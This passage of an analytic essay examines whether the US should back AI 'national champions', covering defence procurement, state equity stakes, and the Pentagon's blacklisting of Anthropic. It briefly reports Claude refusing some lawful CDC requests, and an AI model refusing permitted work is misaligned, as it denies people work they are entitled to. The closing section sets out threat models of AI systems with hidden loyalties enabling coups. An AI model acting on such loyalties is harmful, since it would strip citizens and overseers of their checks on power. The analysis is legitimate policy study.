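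*The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2018) found that the mergers led the Pentagon to award more of its money without competition or after receiving a single bid. The Pentagon also used fewer fixed-price contracts and more cost-plus contracts. Cost-plus contracts repay whatever the contractor spends and add a profit, so the contractor has little reason to keep costs down.

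But Carril and Duggan found no evidence that the mergers made large weapons significantly more expensive. The Defense Department's report didn't find a significant link between mergers and prices either, according to JD Supra's *Report on the State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*. Carril and Duggan think the Pentagon kept prices in check because it is often the only buyer, so a contractor that asks for too much can't sell elsewhere.

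Defenders of consolidation can fairly cite this result, but it covers only the cost of weapons the Pentagon bought. It cannot show whether 51 companies would have thought of better ones. The result may also not apply to AI, because the Pentagon has much less power over AI developers than over weapons makers. In 2025 it offered four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is tiny compared with OpenAI's sales to other customers.

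The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* argues that some parts of the defense industry can't support many companies, because a submarine yard costs billions of dollars and has one customer. The paper calls on the Pentagon to make it easier for new suppliers to enter, but warns against creating competition where it doesn't arise by itself. That advice is sensible for submarines, but frontier AI already has several competing developers, so nobody would have to create competition there.

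### Champions that succeeded and champions that failed

Airbus is probably the best example in favor of national champions. The French and West German governments set it up in 1970, when American companies made most of the world's airliners, and Spain and Britain joined later. The governments lent it money to develop new aircraft and took repayment out of sales, so taxpayers carried much of the risk that an aircraft would fail. In 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. The World Trade Organization later ruled that some of this support was illegal, as was some American support for Boeing.

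Without Airbus, Boeing might now have almost the whole world market for large airliners. Airbus, a European champion, gave airlines a choice that the market alone would probably not have provided. Government support can make an industry more competitive when it goes to a new rival to a foreign giant, but support for a company that already leads tends to reduce competition.

South Korea backed national champions on a larger scale. After Park Chung-hee took power in 1961, his government controlled the banks and steered cheap loans to family-owned conglomerates such as Hyundai and Samsung. In the 1970s it pushed them into making ships, cars, machinery and electronics. The loans came with export targets, and a company that kept missing them could lose its credit. Foreign buyers had no reason to be loyal to a Korean company, so officials could tell from exports which companies were improving.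 The government also usually backed more than one conglomerate in an industry.

Korean exports grew from about $100 million in 1964 to $10 billion in 1977. The system also left the conglomerates with enormous debts, because banks assumed the state would never let these firms fail. Several collapsed during the financial crisis of 1997, and Daewoo followed in 1999, owing more than $50 billion. Few democracies could copy Park's methods, since his government was a dictatorship that suppressed trade unions.

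TSMC also began with state support. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of its initial capital in 1987, and the Dutch company Philips provided more than a quarter. A public research institute supplied engineers and technology, some of it derived from technology licensed from RCA. TSMC made chips designed by other companies, mostly abroad, which could take their orders elsewhere. It also had a domestic rival, UMC, spun off from the same institute. TSMC now leads the world, so a national champion can take the lead in its industry, but by then the state owned only about 6 per cent of the company.

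European governments had much less success with computers. France created CII in 1966 to reduce its dependence on American machines, and Britain promoted the merger that formed ICL in 1968. Both companies relied heavily on orders from their own public sectors. Within a decade CII had merged with a company partly owned by the American firm Honeywell, and in 1990 Japan's Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL.

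National champions probably fared better in aircraft than in computers largely because aircraft go out of date more slowly. An airliner model can sell for 30 years, so long-term public funding is useful. A computer was out of date in a few years, and a company that could count on government orders had less reason to keep up. Airbus, by contrast, had to win over foreign airlines from the beginning. AI models go out of date even faster than computers did.

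### How China treats its own AI companies

In November 2017, China's science ministry picked four AI champions, each to lead one field: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. It added SenseTime for computer vision in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019. The press called them the "national team", but they kept competing with one another.

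Late in 2020 the government began to crack down on some of them. It stopped the share sale of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, and in 2021 it fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for making merchants sell only on its platforms. The same year it blocked Tencent's plan to merge two game-streaming sites. These actions show that the government did not protect its champions in every case. But the crackdown, which lasted into 2022, isn't a good test of competition policy, because it mixed ordinary antitrust cases with an effort to bring powerful businessmen under the Communist Party's control, and it frightened investors away from the whole industry.

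DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu rose without ever having been on the ministry's team. Alibaba was on it, and its Qwen models are among the most popular in the world, so selection doesn't seem to have ruined the companies the ministry chose. But the ministry was poor at predicting which companies and fields would matter. None of the five fields it assigned first was general-purpose language models.

The Wire China reported in June 2026 that a state-backed AI investment fund was finalising talks to invest in DeepSeek's first funding round with outside investors. Such an investment would come after DeepSeek's success, so it could not explain that success. If the fund does invest, it will be worth watching whether officials start to favour DeepSeek over firms that might overtake it.

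American companies are right that China subsidises AI, but China's record gives little support to the claim that it got close to the frontier by choosing a few companies and protecting them. The government subsidised many companies, and the ones it chose had to compete.

### The security case for competition, and the replies

Sitaraman (2020), in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, argues that national security is a reason to break up big technology companies rather than protect them. He expects these companies to become like the big defence contractors, with the Pentagon unable to switch suppliers and taxpayers' money going to profits instead of research. He cites a government audit which found that 67 per cent of 183 major weapons contracts involved no competition.

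He also argues that a protected company will hold back inventions that threaten its business. In the 1930s Bell's engineers developed recording devices that could have become answering machines, but managers blocked them because they feared people would use the telephone less. This is an example of Arrow's argument, and Google's delay in releasing its chatbot may be a more recent one.

One of his historical examples is weaker. Following the legal scholar Tim Wu, he contrasts Japan, which protected electronics companies such as NEC and Toshiba in the 1980s, with the United States, which spent more than a decade suing IBM and got Microsoft and Apple. But Porter and Sakakibara count semiconductors, video recorders and fax machines among Japan's most competitive industries. The contrast works better for computer software, where Japan had little competition outside video games and little success.

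Sitaraman rejects the objection that small companies can't afford advanced research. He says that the broken-up companies would still be rich and that the government should pay for more research itself. He also suggests that it could build a public store of data for training AI. He wrote this before the cost of frontier AI rose sharply. The whole federal research budget, including medicine and defence, is about $200 billion a year, far less than the largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Public money could pay for research that companies neglect, but it could hardly replace their spending.

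Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made a related argument in a speech at the Carnegie Endowment in March 2024. The speech, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), appeared a week later as the article *America Has a Resilience Problem* (2024). Her first concern is that a country with one supplier has no backup if that supplier fails. In 2021 an explosion in Louisiana destroyed the only plant in North America that made black powder, which the armed forces need for mortar shells, artillery rounds and Tomahawk missiles. The armed forces could face a similar problem if they relied on a single AI model and somebody found a serious flaw in it.

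Khan's main example against national champions is Boeing. A White House adviser in the 1990s called it a "de facto national champion", and in 1997 the government let it buy McDonnell Douglas, its only American rival in airliners. Khan argues that Boeing then innovated less, let quality slip and treated its engineers as a cost. She adds that China made aircraft orders depend on American policy, including whether the US sent warships into the Taiwan Strait.

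The Lexington Institute's *Lina Khan’s “National Champions” Canard* replies that Khan is attacking something that doesn't exist. It says that American companies face competition from all over the world, and that only large ones can afford advanced technology when a single chip factory can cost $20 billion. It quotes Dorothy Robyn, an economic adviser to President Clinton, who writes that the United States has avoided national champions and that Airbus is the real example of one.

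Robyn makes a good point about Airbus. Khan says that the champions of Europe and Japan fell behind and are long forgotten, but her own speech cites Airbus as a rival that outspends Boeing on research. Robyn's reply is less convincing about Boeing, which declined despite facing a strong foreign competitor for more than 20 years. Airlines could not easily leave Boeing because the only other supplier had years of orders to fill. When a country's last two companies in an industry merge, foreign competition may not make up for the loss.

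Lexington also reports a complaint from the US Chamber of Commerce that Khan's agency slowed mergers between medium-sized companies, which might have helped them compete with the biggest. This fits the theory of Aghion and colleagues, in which fierce competition discourages only the laggards. Two struggling AI developers that merged could become a stronger rival to OpenAI, whereas OpenAI buying Anthropic would remove a rival.

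Writing for the research institute AI Now, Glickman, Kak and Myers West say that promoting national monopolies "does not necessarily lead to national competitiveness". The record supports that qualified claim. National champions have sometimes worked, and we can say fairly precisely when.

### Which cases resemble American AI

| Case | Position when support began | Did it have to win foreign customers? | Could domestic rivals compete? | Outcome |
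|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Behind | Yes | Few tried | Overtook Boeing |
| South Korean conglomerates | Behind | Yes, as a condition of credit | Yes, usually several per industry | Fast growth, then a debt crisis |
| TSMC | Behind | Yes | Yes | World leader |
| European computer makers | Behind | Not much | Hardly | Failure |
| Japanese car makers | Behind | Yes | Yes, against MITI's wishes | World leaders |
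| China's AI team | Behind | No | Yes | Mixed, with DeepSeek outside it |
| Bell before 1984 | Ahead | No | No | Great inventions, but little room for others' |
| Boeing after 1997 | Ahead | Yes | No | Decline |

The clearest successes among national champions were companies that began behind a foreign leader. South Korean officials could judge whether their shipbuilders and steelmakers were making progress because Japan already had good ships and steel mills to compare them with. American AI developers are already at the front, and nobody can tell them what the next important method will be, so officials who favour one company are also betting on its ideas.

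South Korea could also punish a company for failing to export. Washington has no comparable power over its AI developers. Foreign customers can discipline them by refusing to buy, but that discipline weakens if American diplomats press allies to choose American models, or if officials treat every signed contract as a success.

Domestic rivalry matters especially in AI because newcomers have so often advanced the field. Bell is the only protected company in the table that invented a great deal at the frontier. Its profits were regulated, its income was secure for decades, and it had to license its best inventions to others. An AI champion would have to accept similar duties for the comparison to hold.

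Defenders of national champions have one good answer to this evidence. The studies of Bell follow innovation for five to eight years, and the Japanese study covers almost two decades. Someone who expects the AI race to end in two years could accept every result and still want to concentrate resources now, because the harm from weaker competition would come after the race was over. That argument depends on premise 2 in its strongest form and on a way to concentrate resources that takes less than two years.

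The historical case for national champions is stronger for making chips than for making AI models. The United States is behind TSMC in advanced chip manufacturing, the technology it needs to match is known, and a factory costs so much that private investors may hesitate to fund one. Intel, in which the US government took a stake in 2025, is in a position similar to that of Airbus in the 1970s. The record suggests government support is most likely to work if Intel has to win orders from companies like Nvidia and AMD, which are free to stay with TSMC.

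## How company and government interests become tied

Intel can earn its orders in open competition only if Nvidia and AMD are free to buy elsewhere. That freedom is harder to guarantee when the same government owns part of Intel and decides which chips Nvidia and AMD may export, as the American government has done since August 2025. State support changes how officials treat a company and what the company dares to refuse, so Premise 4 is a political claim as well as an economic one.

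### Contracts, shares and a cut of exports

Defence contracts are the most familiar tie. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence officials vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and Claude separately passed the highest level of cloud security certification for unclassified data. A newcomer with a better model would have to wait for its own approvals, so early contracts can protect a supplier from competitors even if nobody intends them to.

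Contracts can also impose duties unrelated to the product. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about the software company Palantir, reports that an executive order now requires contractors to tell the White House about requests they receive from Congress. A developer with a defence contract would presumably have to tell the White House whenever a congressional committee asked about its models.

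Ownership ties the two sides more closely. In August 2025 the government put $8.9 billion into Intel for about 9.9 per cent of its common stock, without a seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The money came from grants under the CHIPS Act, so Congress did not have to approve new spending. In May 2026 the Commerce Department, which also promotes IBM's export packages, agreed to give IBM, the chip maker GlobalFoundries and seven other quantum computing companies $2 billion in exchange for shares. By July the government had announced 30 such investments, worth $26.7 billion, and the Commerce Department had made more than half of them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026). The government also turned to seven chip firms that month.

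A month after the Intel deal, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had no part in it, and no public evidence contradicts him. But Nvidia needed the administration's permission to sell chips to China at the time, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether it invested for commercial reasons or as a favour to the administration.

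A stake in OpenAI would take the government into frontier AI itself. According to Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, President Trump confirmed in June 2026 that officials were discussing stakes in AI developers, and CNBC reported that they had talked to Sam Altman about the idea for over a year. In July the press reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI has since sought from investors, those shares would be worth $70 billion, more than two and a half times the 30 investments combined. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks. When TIME asked Trump around the end of September whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might".

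The government has also taken a share of companies' revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. In December he allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the sales. Officials judge whether a sale would help China's armed forces, and under these terms the Treasury earns money only if they approve the sale.

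### Help with power, protection from state laws and election money

AI data centres need land and a great deal of electricity, and the US government has offered both. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for data centres and new power plants. In November it lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years. The loan also lowers the risk that Microsoft's data centres will run short of power.

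Banner and Backbone cites a ProPublica report that the Pentagon is considering an even larger loan, of up to $15 billion, to Hadrian, a start-up that would build automated weapons factories. That is almost twice what Hadrian is worth. Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm is one of the company's backers. Hadrian does not develop AI models, but a loan of that size to a frontier developer would give the government a strong interest in keeping the borrower in business.

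OpenAI's finance chief suggested something similar in November 2025, when she said the government might guarantee the financing of AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark after an outcry. David Sacks replied for the White House that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and if one failed, others would take its place. His refusal was believable only because there were several developers, and a government that had reduced them to one or two could not have said the same.

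Companies also want protection from the states, which have passed more AI laws than Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a budget bill's ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over such laws. The order also made part of a $42 billion broadband programme depend on states not having laws the administration considers burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit and lost funding may discourage a state from passing one.

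Company owners and executives can help politicians in return. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to spend on elections. It opposes candidates who favour strict state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want more safeguards. Although Leading the Future had at least five times as much money, voters heard from both sides because the companies disagreed. A lone national champion would have no rival with enough money to campaign against it.

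The last tie arises without any agreement, because American economic growth depends partly on AI investment. Spending related to AI accounted for about 38 per cent of that growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to a St. Louis Fed analysis cited by Futurism. Some economists dispute the figure, partly because much of the money buys imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Even if the true share is half that, a sharp fall in AI investment would slow the economy noticeably, and voters tend to blame whoever is in office. Officials therefore have a reason to avoid any rule or lawsuit that might frighten investors, even if no company asks them to.

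### Capture and command

These ties can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is capture, in which companies steer the state that is meant to oversee them. A competition authority would be captured, for example, if it dropped a sound case to protect a favoured company. The other is command, in which the state uses its contracts, licences or shares to make companies do things that no law requires. Under command, a company might change what its model tells voters because it feared losing an export licence.

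Ordinary influence differs from both government capture and company obedience. Companies may lobby and lose, and a ministry that dislikes a supplier's terms may buy from someone else. A captured government and an obedient company look much the same from outside, because in both cases the two sides seem to agree about everything. Telling them apart requires knowing what each would have done without the pressure.

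The AI Now Institute gives the fullest argument that capture has occurred. It describes how companies cited the race with China to oppose a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. It argues that talk of a race has more recently brought them direct investment, subsidies and export controls, which amount to an industrial policy for the firms that are already dominant. President Biden attached a few conditions to this support, such as the use of renewable energy, and Trump removed them. AI Now also points to officials who came from the industry, including Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had worked at Scale AI.

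These facts are documented, but they don't prove that the companies caused the policies. Bills fail for many reasons, and an official who came from Scale AI may sincerely hold the same views he held there. AI Now itself notes that export controls deprived Nvidia and the software company Oracle of a large market and left both deeply unhappy. A government fully controlled by the industry would not have imposed them. The evidence fits partial capture better, in which companies often get help but can lose when officials care enough about something else.

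AI companies have also moved towards what the government wants. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google ended its ban on weapons and surveillance work in February 2025 despite staff protests. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has warned that an industry that takes people's jobs and rejects the military should expect the state to nationalise it, according to Futurism. Such warnings may have some effect, but companies also earn money from defence work, so a policy change alone is weak evidence that the government is directing them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is much better evidence, because it went to court and the judge published what each side had demanded.

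### The two limits Anthropic kept

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, whose terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

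In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its terms with a promise that the armed forces could put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include the "all lawful uses" wording.

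Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier could hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence, to force it to supply Claude without limits.

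Those threats contradict each other, because a supplier cannot easily be both too dangerous to use and so important that the government must compel it to deliver. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military. Prospect reports that no American company had received the designation before, and that officials had mostly used it for Chinese equipment makers such as Huawei.

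### Why Anthropic won in one court and lost in another

The Pentagon used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, so headlines reporting a win or a loss could both be right.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The law at issue concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system. The government first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it, but dropped that argument and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining reason was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair procedure. She also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation, telling Anthropic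 "we are very close here".

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse tasks the armed forces needed. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California findings and that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, but thought this had made no difference.

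Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary idea of a supply chain attack, in which the supplier hides what it has done. But the majority's fear had some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem quickly, and Claude Gov was a different product, but the incident shows that a model's built-in restrictions can get in the way of lawful government work.

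The Pentagon may now remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Lin's order still blocks the wider ban, so other agencies may use Claude, and a company that makes aircraft for the Air Force may use it for unrelated business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

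### Needed by one department and banned by another

During the legal dispute, the government kept using Claude and showed interest in its successor. American forces used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in May that the new Mythos model was "a separate national security moment", because it could find and repair weaknesses in software. By August, officials were discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

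Trump scrapped a plan to make companies give the government 90 days to review each new model before release. According to Prospect, the government now asks them to give it 30 days voluntarily. An executive order on 2 June also set up voluntary tests run by the National Security Agency. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an order that kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable from foreign users for nearly three weeks. The order showed that a company could lose foreign users if officials did not trust its safeguards.

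Prospect treats the June order as part of Trump's grudge against the company. The timing fits that view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that officials had just heard how to get around Fable's safeguards. Officials withdrew the order fairly soon, whereas the Pentagon kept its designation. The larger problem is that the government acted through export controls, which leave much more to the officials in charge than safety standards set by Congress for dangerous models would. Under such standards, a company would know in advance what it had to do, and a court could check whether officials had treated it like its rivals.

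The government's contradictory treatment of Anthropic became clear in November. On the 15th The Wall Street Journal reported that the Commerce Secretary was expected to name Anthropic among the country's AI champions. Four days later Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on the 20th Michael told CNBC the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers", and said a supplier whose terms excluded weapons work was a risk to it.

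Anthropic's shares closed at $97 on their first day and fell below $88 before trading began on the second. They had already dropped from a high of $115 before Michael spoke, so he could not have caused the whole decline. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, still complained that the administration needed to coordinate its messages and that it was "maybe not the day to be on CNBC". He was concerned with the share price and did not ask whether the designation was right. When a government depends on the stock market, complaints like this can begin to soften what its officials are willing to say in public.

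### Whether a company can check a government

The company and the government each had less power over the other than popular accounts of the case suggest. These accounts often describe either a principled company standing up to an overbearing state or an arrogant one trying to run the armed forces, and there is some truth in both.

Anthropic did check the government in a small way. It refused to supply one product for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the government had to look elsewhere or do without. Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon's $200 million was only about 0.01% of the company's later valuation by investors. A national champion that relied on the state for much of its revenue would have found it much harder to refuse. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, so only a law, or the same refusal from every capable developer, could prevent these uses.

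Defenders of the Pentagon have a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the California ruling underrates the uncertainty that armed forces face when a key supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters elect the president and Congress, not Amodei, to decide how the country fights. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

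This is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic, which Judge Lin said it was free to do, but a poor one for forbidding an aircraft maker to use Claude for its payroll. That part of the order would not have made any weapon more reliable, and its main effect was to make refusal more damaging. The episode meets the test for command, since officials demanded something that no law required and threatened to punish a refusal. The attempt only partly succeeded, because the company did not give in and a court later struck down the harshest part.

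OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Zier, who works on national security strategy at OpenAI, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence. If the limits are the same, the Pentagon punished another company for terms it accepted from OpenAI, which supports Lin's finding that it was reacting to criticism. But contracts with similar wording can still differ over who decides what it means, and outsiders cannot compare the full texts.

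Anthropic's petition argues that the appeals court's ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic is a party to the case, but the worry is fair. Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, officials could apply the supply chain label to any of them, and a company would have good reason to settle privately before they did. This dispute doesn't show capture, since Anthropic lost far more from the government than it gained, but a company in its position could gain from the export programme.

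### Shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority

A government that owns shares in an AI company has at least four jobs, and doing one of them well can make another harder.

| Job | What officials want | How it conflicts with another job |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | A rising share price | The regulator may have to delay a profitable model |
| Customer | Steady supply on the government's terms | The regulator may have to suspend a model the armed forces use |
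| Regulator | Safe models and honest test results | Bad results make the government's shares worth less |
| Competition authority | Rivals that can win the company's customers | Each lost customer lowers the shareholder's profit |

If the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI, for example, it would lose $7 billion from an antitrust case that cut the company's $1.4 trillion value by a tenth. Officials might bring the case anyway, but OpenAI's lawyers would be sure to cite that loss as a reason not to.

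Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that the public can still safely own a share of AI companies. He points out that governments rarely nationalise an industry by seizing it, and that equity, subsidies, contracts and export controls can gradually have a similar effect. He would place any shares in a separate fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have few or no voting rights and no power over model outputs. Companies would not get immunity from antitrust law, a waiver of liability, preference in procurement or a promise of rescue. He also wants the public to receive something other than money, such as cheap computing for universities and start-ups.

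Kalash sees why a company might like the idea. Giving up a few per cent of its shares could work as "political insurance" and cost it less than a hostile law or a break-up. His safeguards deal well with the formal conflicts of interest, because a fund without votes can't give a company orders. They do less to stop the president who appoints the regulators from also claiming credit for the fund's returns. Norway's main sovereign wealth fund avoids this problem by investing only abroad, in companies that Norway's government does not regulate at home. An American AI fund would mostly own shares in companies that American officials oversee.

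Adam Thierer rejects public ownership altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He treats full nationalisation and small equity stakes as the same mistake, because both replace competition with political decisions. Officials, he argues, would choose which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

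Thierer probably exaggerates when he puts a passive 5 per cent stake in the same class as full state control. But he could make more of the advantage that taxes have over a stake. The government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits, so it gains when AI companies prosper, whichever of them leads. A stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to want OpenAI to beat Anthropic. Altman has suggested that other developers make the same offer, which would remove that bias, but the government would still own shares only in today's leaders and not in a start-up that might replace them.

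Sharing the gains from AI with the public has supporters who agree on little else. Trump has spoken of the public becoming "a partner with the companies". Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump said that their views on the economics "aren't that far apart". In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that could pay its returns to American households.

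Sharing AI's gains with the public is a reasonable aim, since a technology that displaces workers could make a few shareholders extremely rich. But a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would do little to achieve this. The shares are worth $70 billion, or roughly $200 for each American, and the company loses money, so it has no profits to pay out yet. Half of OpenAI would come to about $2,000 each, but a government that owned that much would find it hard to stay out of the company's decisions.

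### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and security measures. If close ties to government made companies easier to supervise, that should have been evident in this accord. Anthropic joined four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from defence work, so the exclusion did not stop the government from treating it as a partner in other matters.

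The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law and might mainly lose the administration's goodwill. That could be a strong incentive to comply for a company that wants an export licence, but officials can also withdraw their goodwill for other reasons, as they did with Anthropic. A public audit by an auditor the companies did not choose would be real progress, but so far the accord has produced only commitments to oversight. Trump also rejected calls that month to slow the development of AI, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

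OpenAI soon faced firmer scrutiny from California, whose attorney general sued the company on 16 November over how it tests its models. OpenAI calls the case unfair, and the court has not yet ruled. California has no export licences or defence contracts to offer OpenAI, and it did not need the company's consent to sue.

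## Whether concentrated AI power endangers democracy at home

California's lawsuit matters because OpenAI will have to obey if the court rules against it. Under premise 5, the power of favoured firms at home is a lesser danger than losing to China, because courts and voters could curb the firms later. That depends on the firms still having to obey court rulings.

### Market share, influence and force

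People who call AI companies too powerful may mean that they have too much of the market, too much political influence, or the ability to coerce people. A company with a large market share can raise its prices, but its customers can leave and a competition authority can take it to court. A company with political influence can get laws written to suit it, but it can also lose, as the industry did when the Senate rejected the ban on enforcing state AI laws. Coercion means using force or the threat of force to make people do something, whatever the voters or the law have decided. In a democracy only the state can coerce on a large scale, and it relies on soldiers, police officers and officials who can refuse an unlawful order.

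Power is concentrated when a few people can decide matters for many without effective checks, which requires far more than a large market share. The leading AI developers have considerable influence but can coerce almost nobody. Premise 5 is in doubt only if market share can lead to influence, and influence to the power to coerce.

Money makes the first of these steps easy. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects the sums to become enormous. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of the American economy, which would be $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. If companies that make AI, chips and applications earned $3 trillion a year, he thinks investors might value them at $30 trillion and personal fortunes might reach well into the trillions. Ten months after the essay, Anthropic alone was worth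 almost $2 trillion.

Amodei also worries about ordinary people's bargaining power. Governments have to listen to their citizens partly because the economy cannot run without them. If AI did most of the work, strikes would no longer put pressure on governments, and a small group of very rich people could steer policy. Everyone else could still vote but would have lost their economic leverage. He worries that this has already begun, because the government and the technology companies share an interest in data-centre growth. He thinks this shared interest has made companies reluctant to criticise the government and the government hostile to AI regulation.

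Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is a partial exception. He writes that people warned him it would suffer for speaking against government policy, but that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. But the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic a month after the essay appeared, so the warnings had some basis.

### How a lead in AI could become the power to coerce

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in and voted the decree down within hours, partly because many of the soldiers and police officers did little to stop them.

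Aschenbrenner fears that dictators will replace such people with obedient machines. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute, argues that the same could happen in an established democracy. A developer's lead in the market could then turn into the power to coerce in stages:

1. Rising costs, faster progress or a government merger leave one developer far ahead of the others.
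2. It keeps its strongest systems to itself or shares them with a few officials, because they would be dangerous in public hands.
3. AI takes over most of the research, so fewer employees know what the systems can do.
4. The armed forces and ministries adopt the developer's systems, which are the best available, and replace people with them.
5. Whoever commands those systems can give orders that the people they replaced would have refused.

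Forethought describes three ways AI systems could end up serving a few people. They could be openly loyal to the head of an institution. For example, an army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the president, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the public while favouring somebody else. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use its advice on strategy, persuasion and cyber operations against everyone else.

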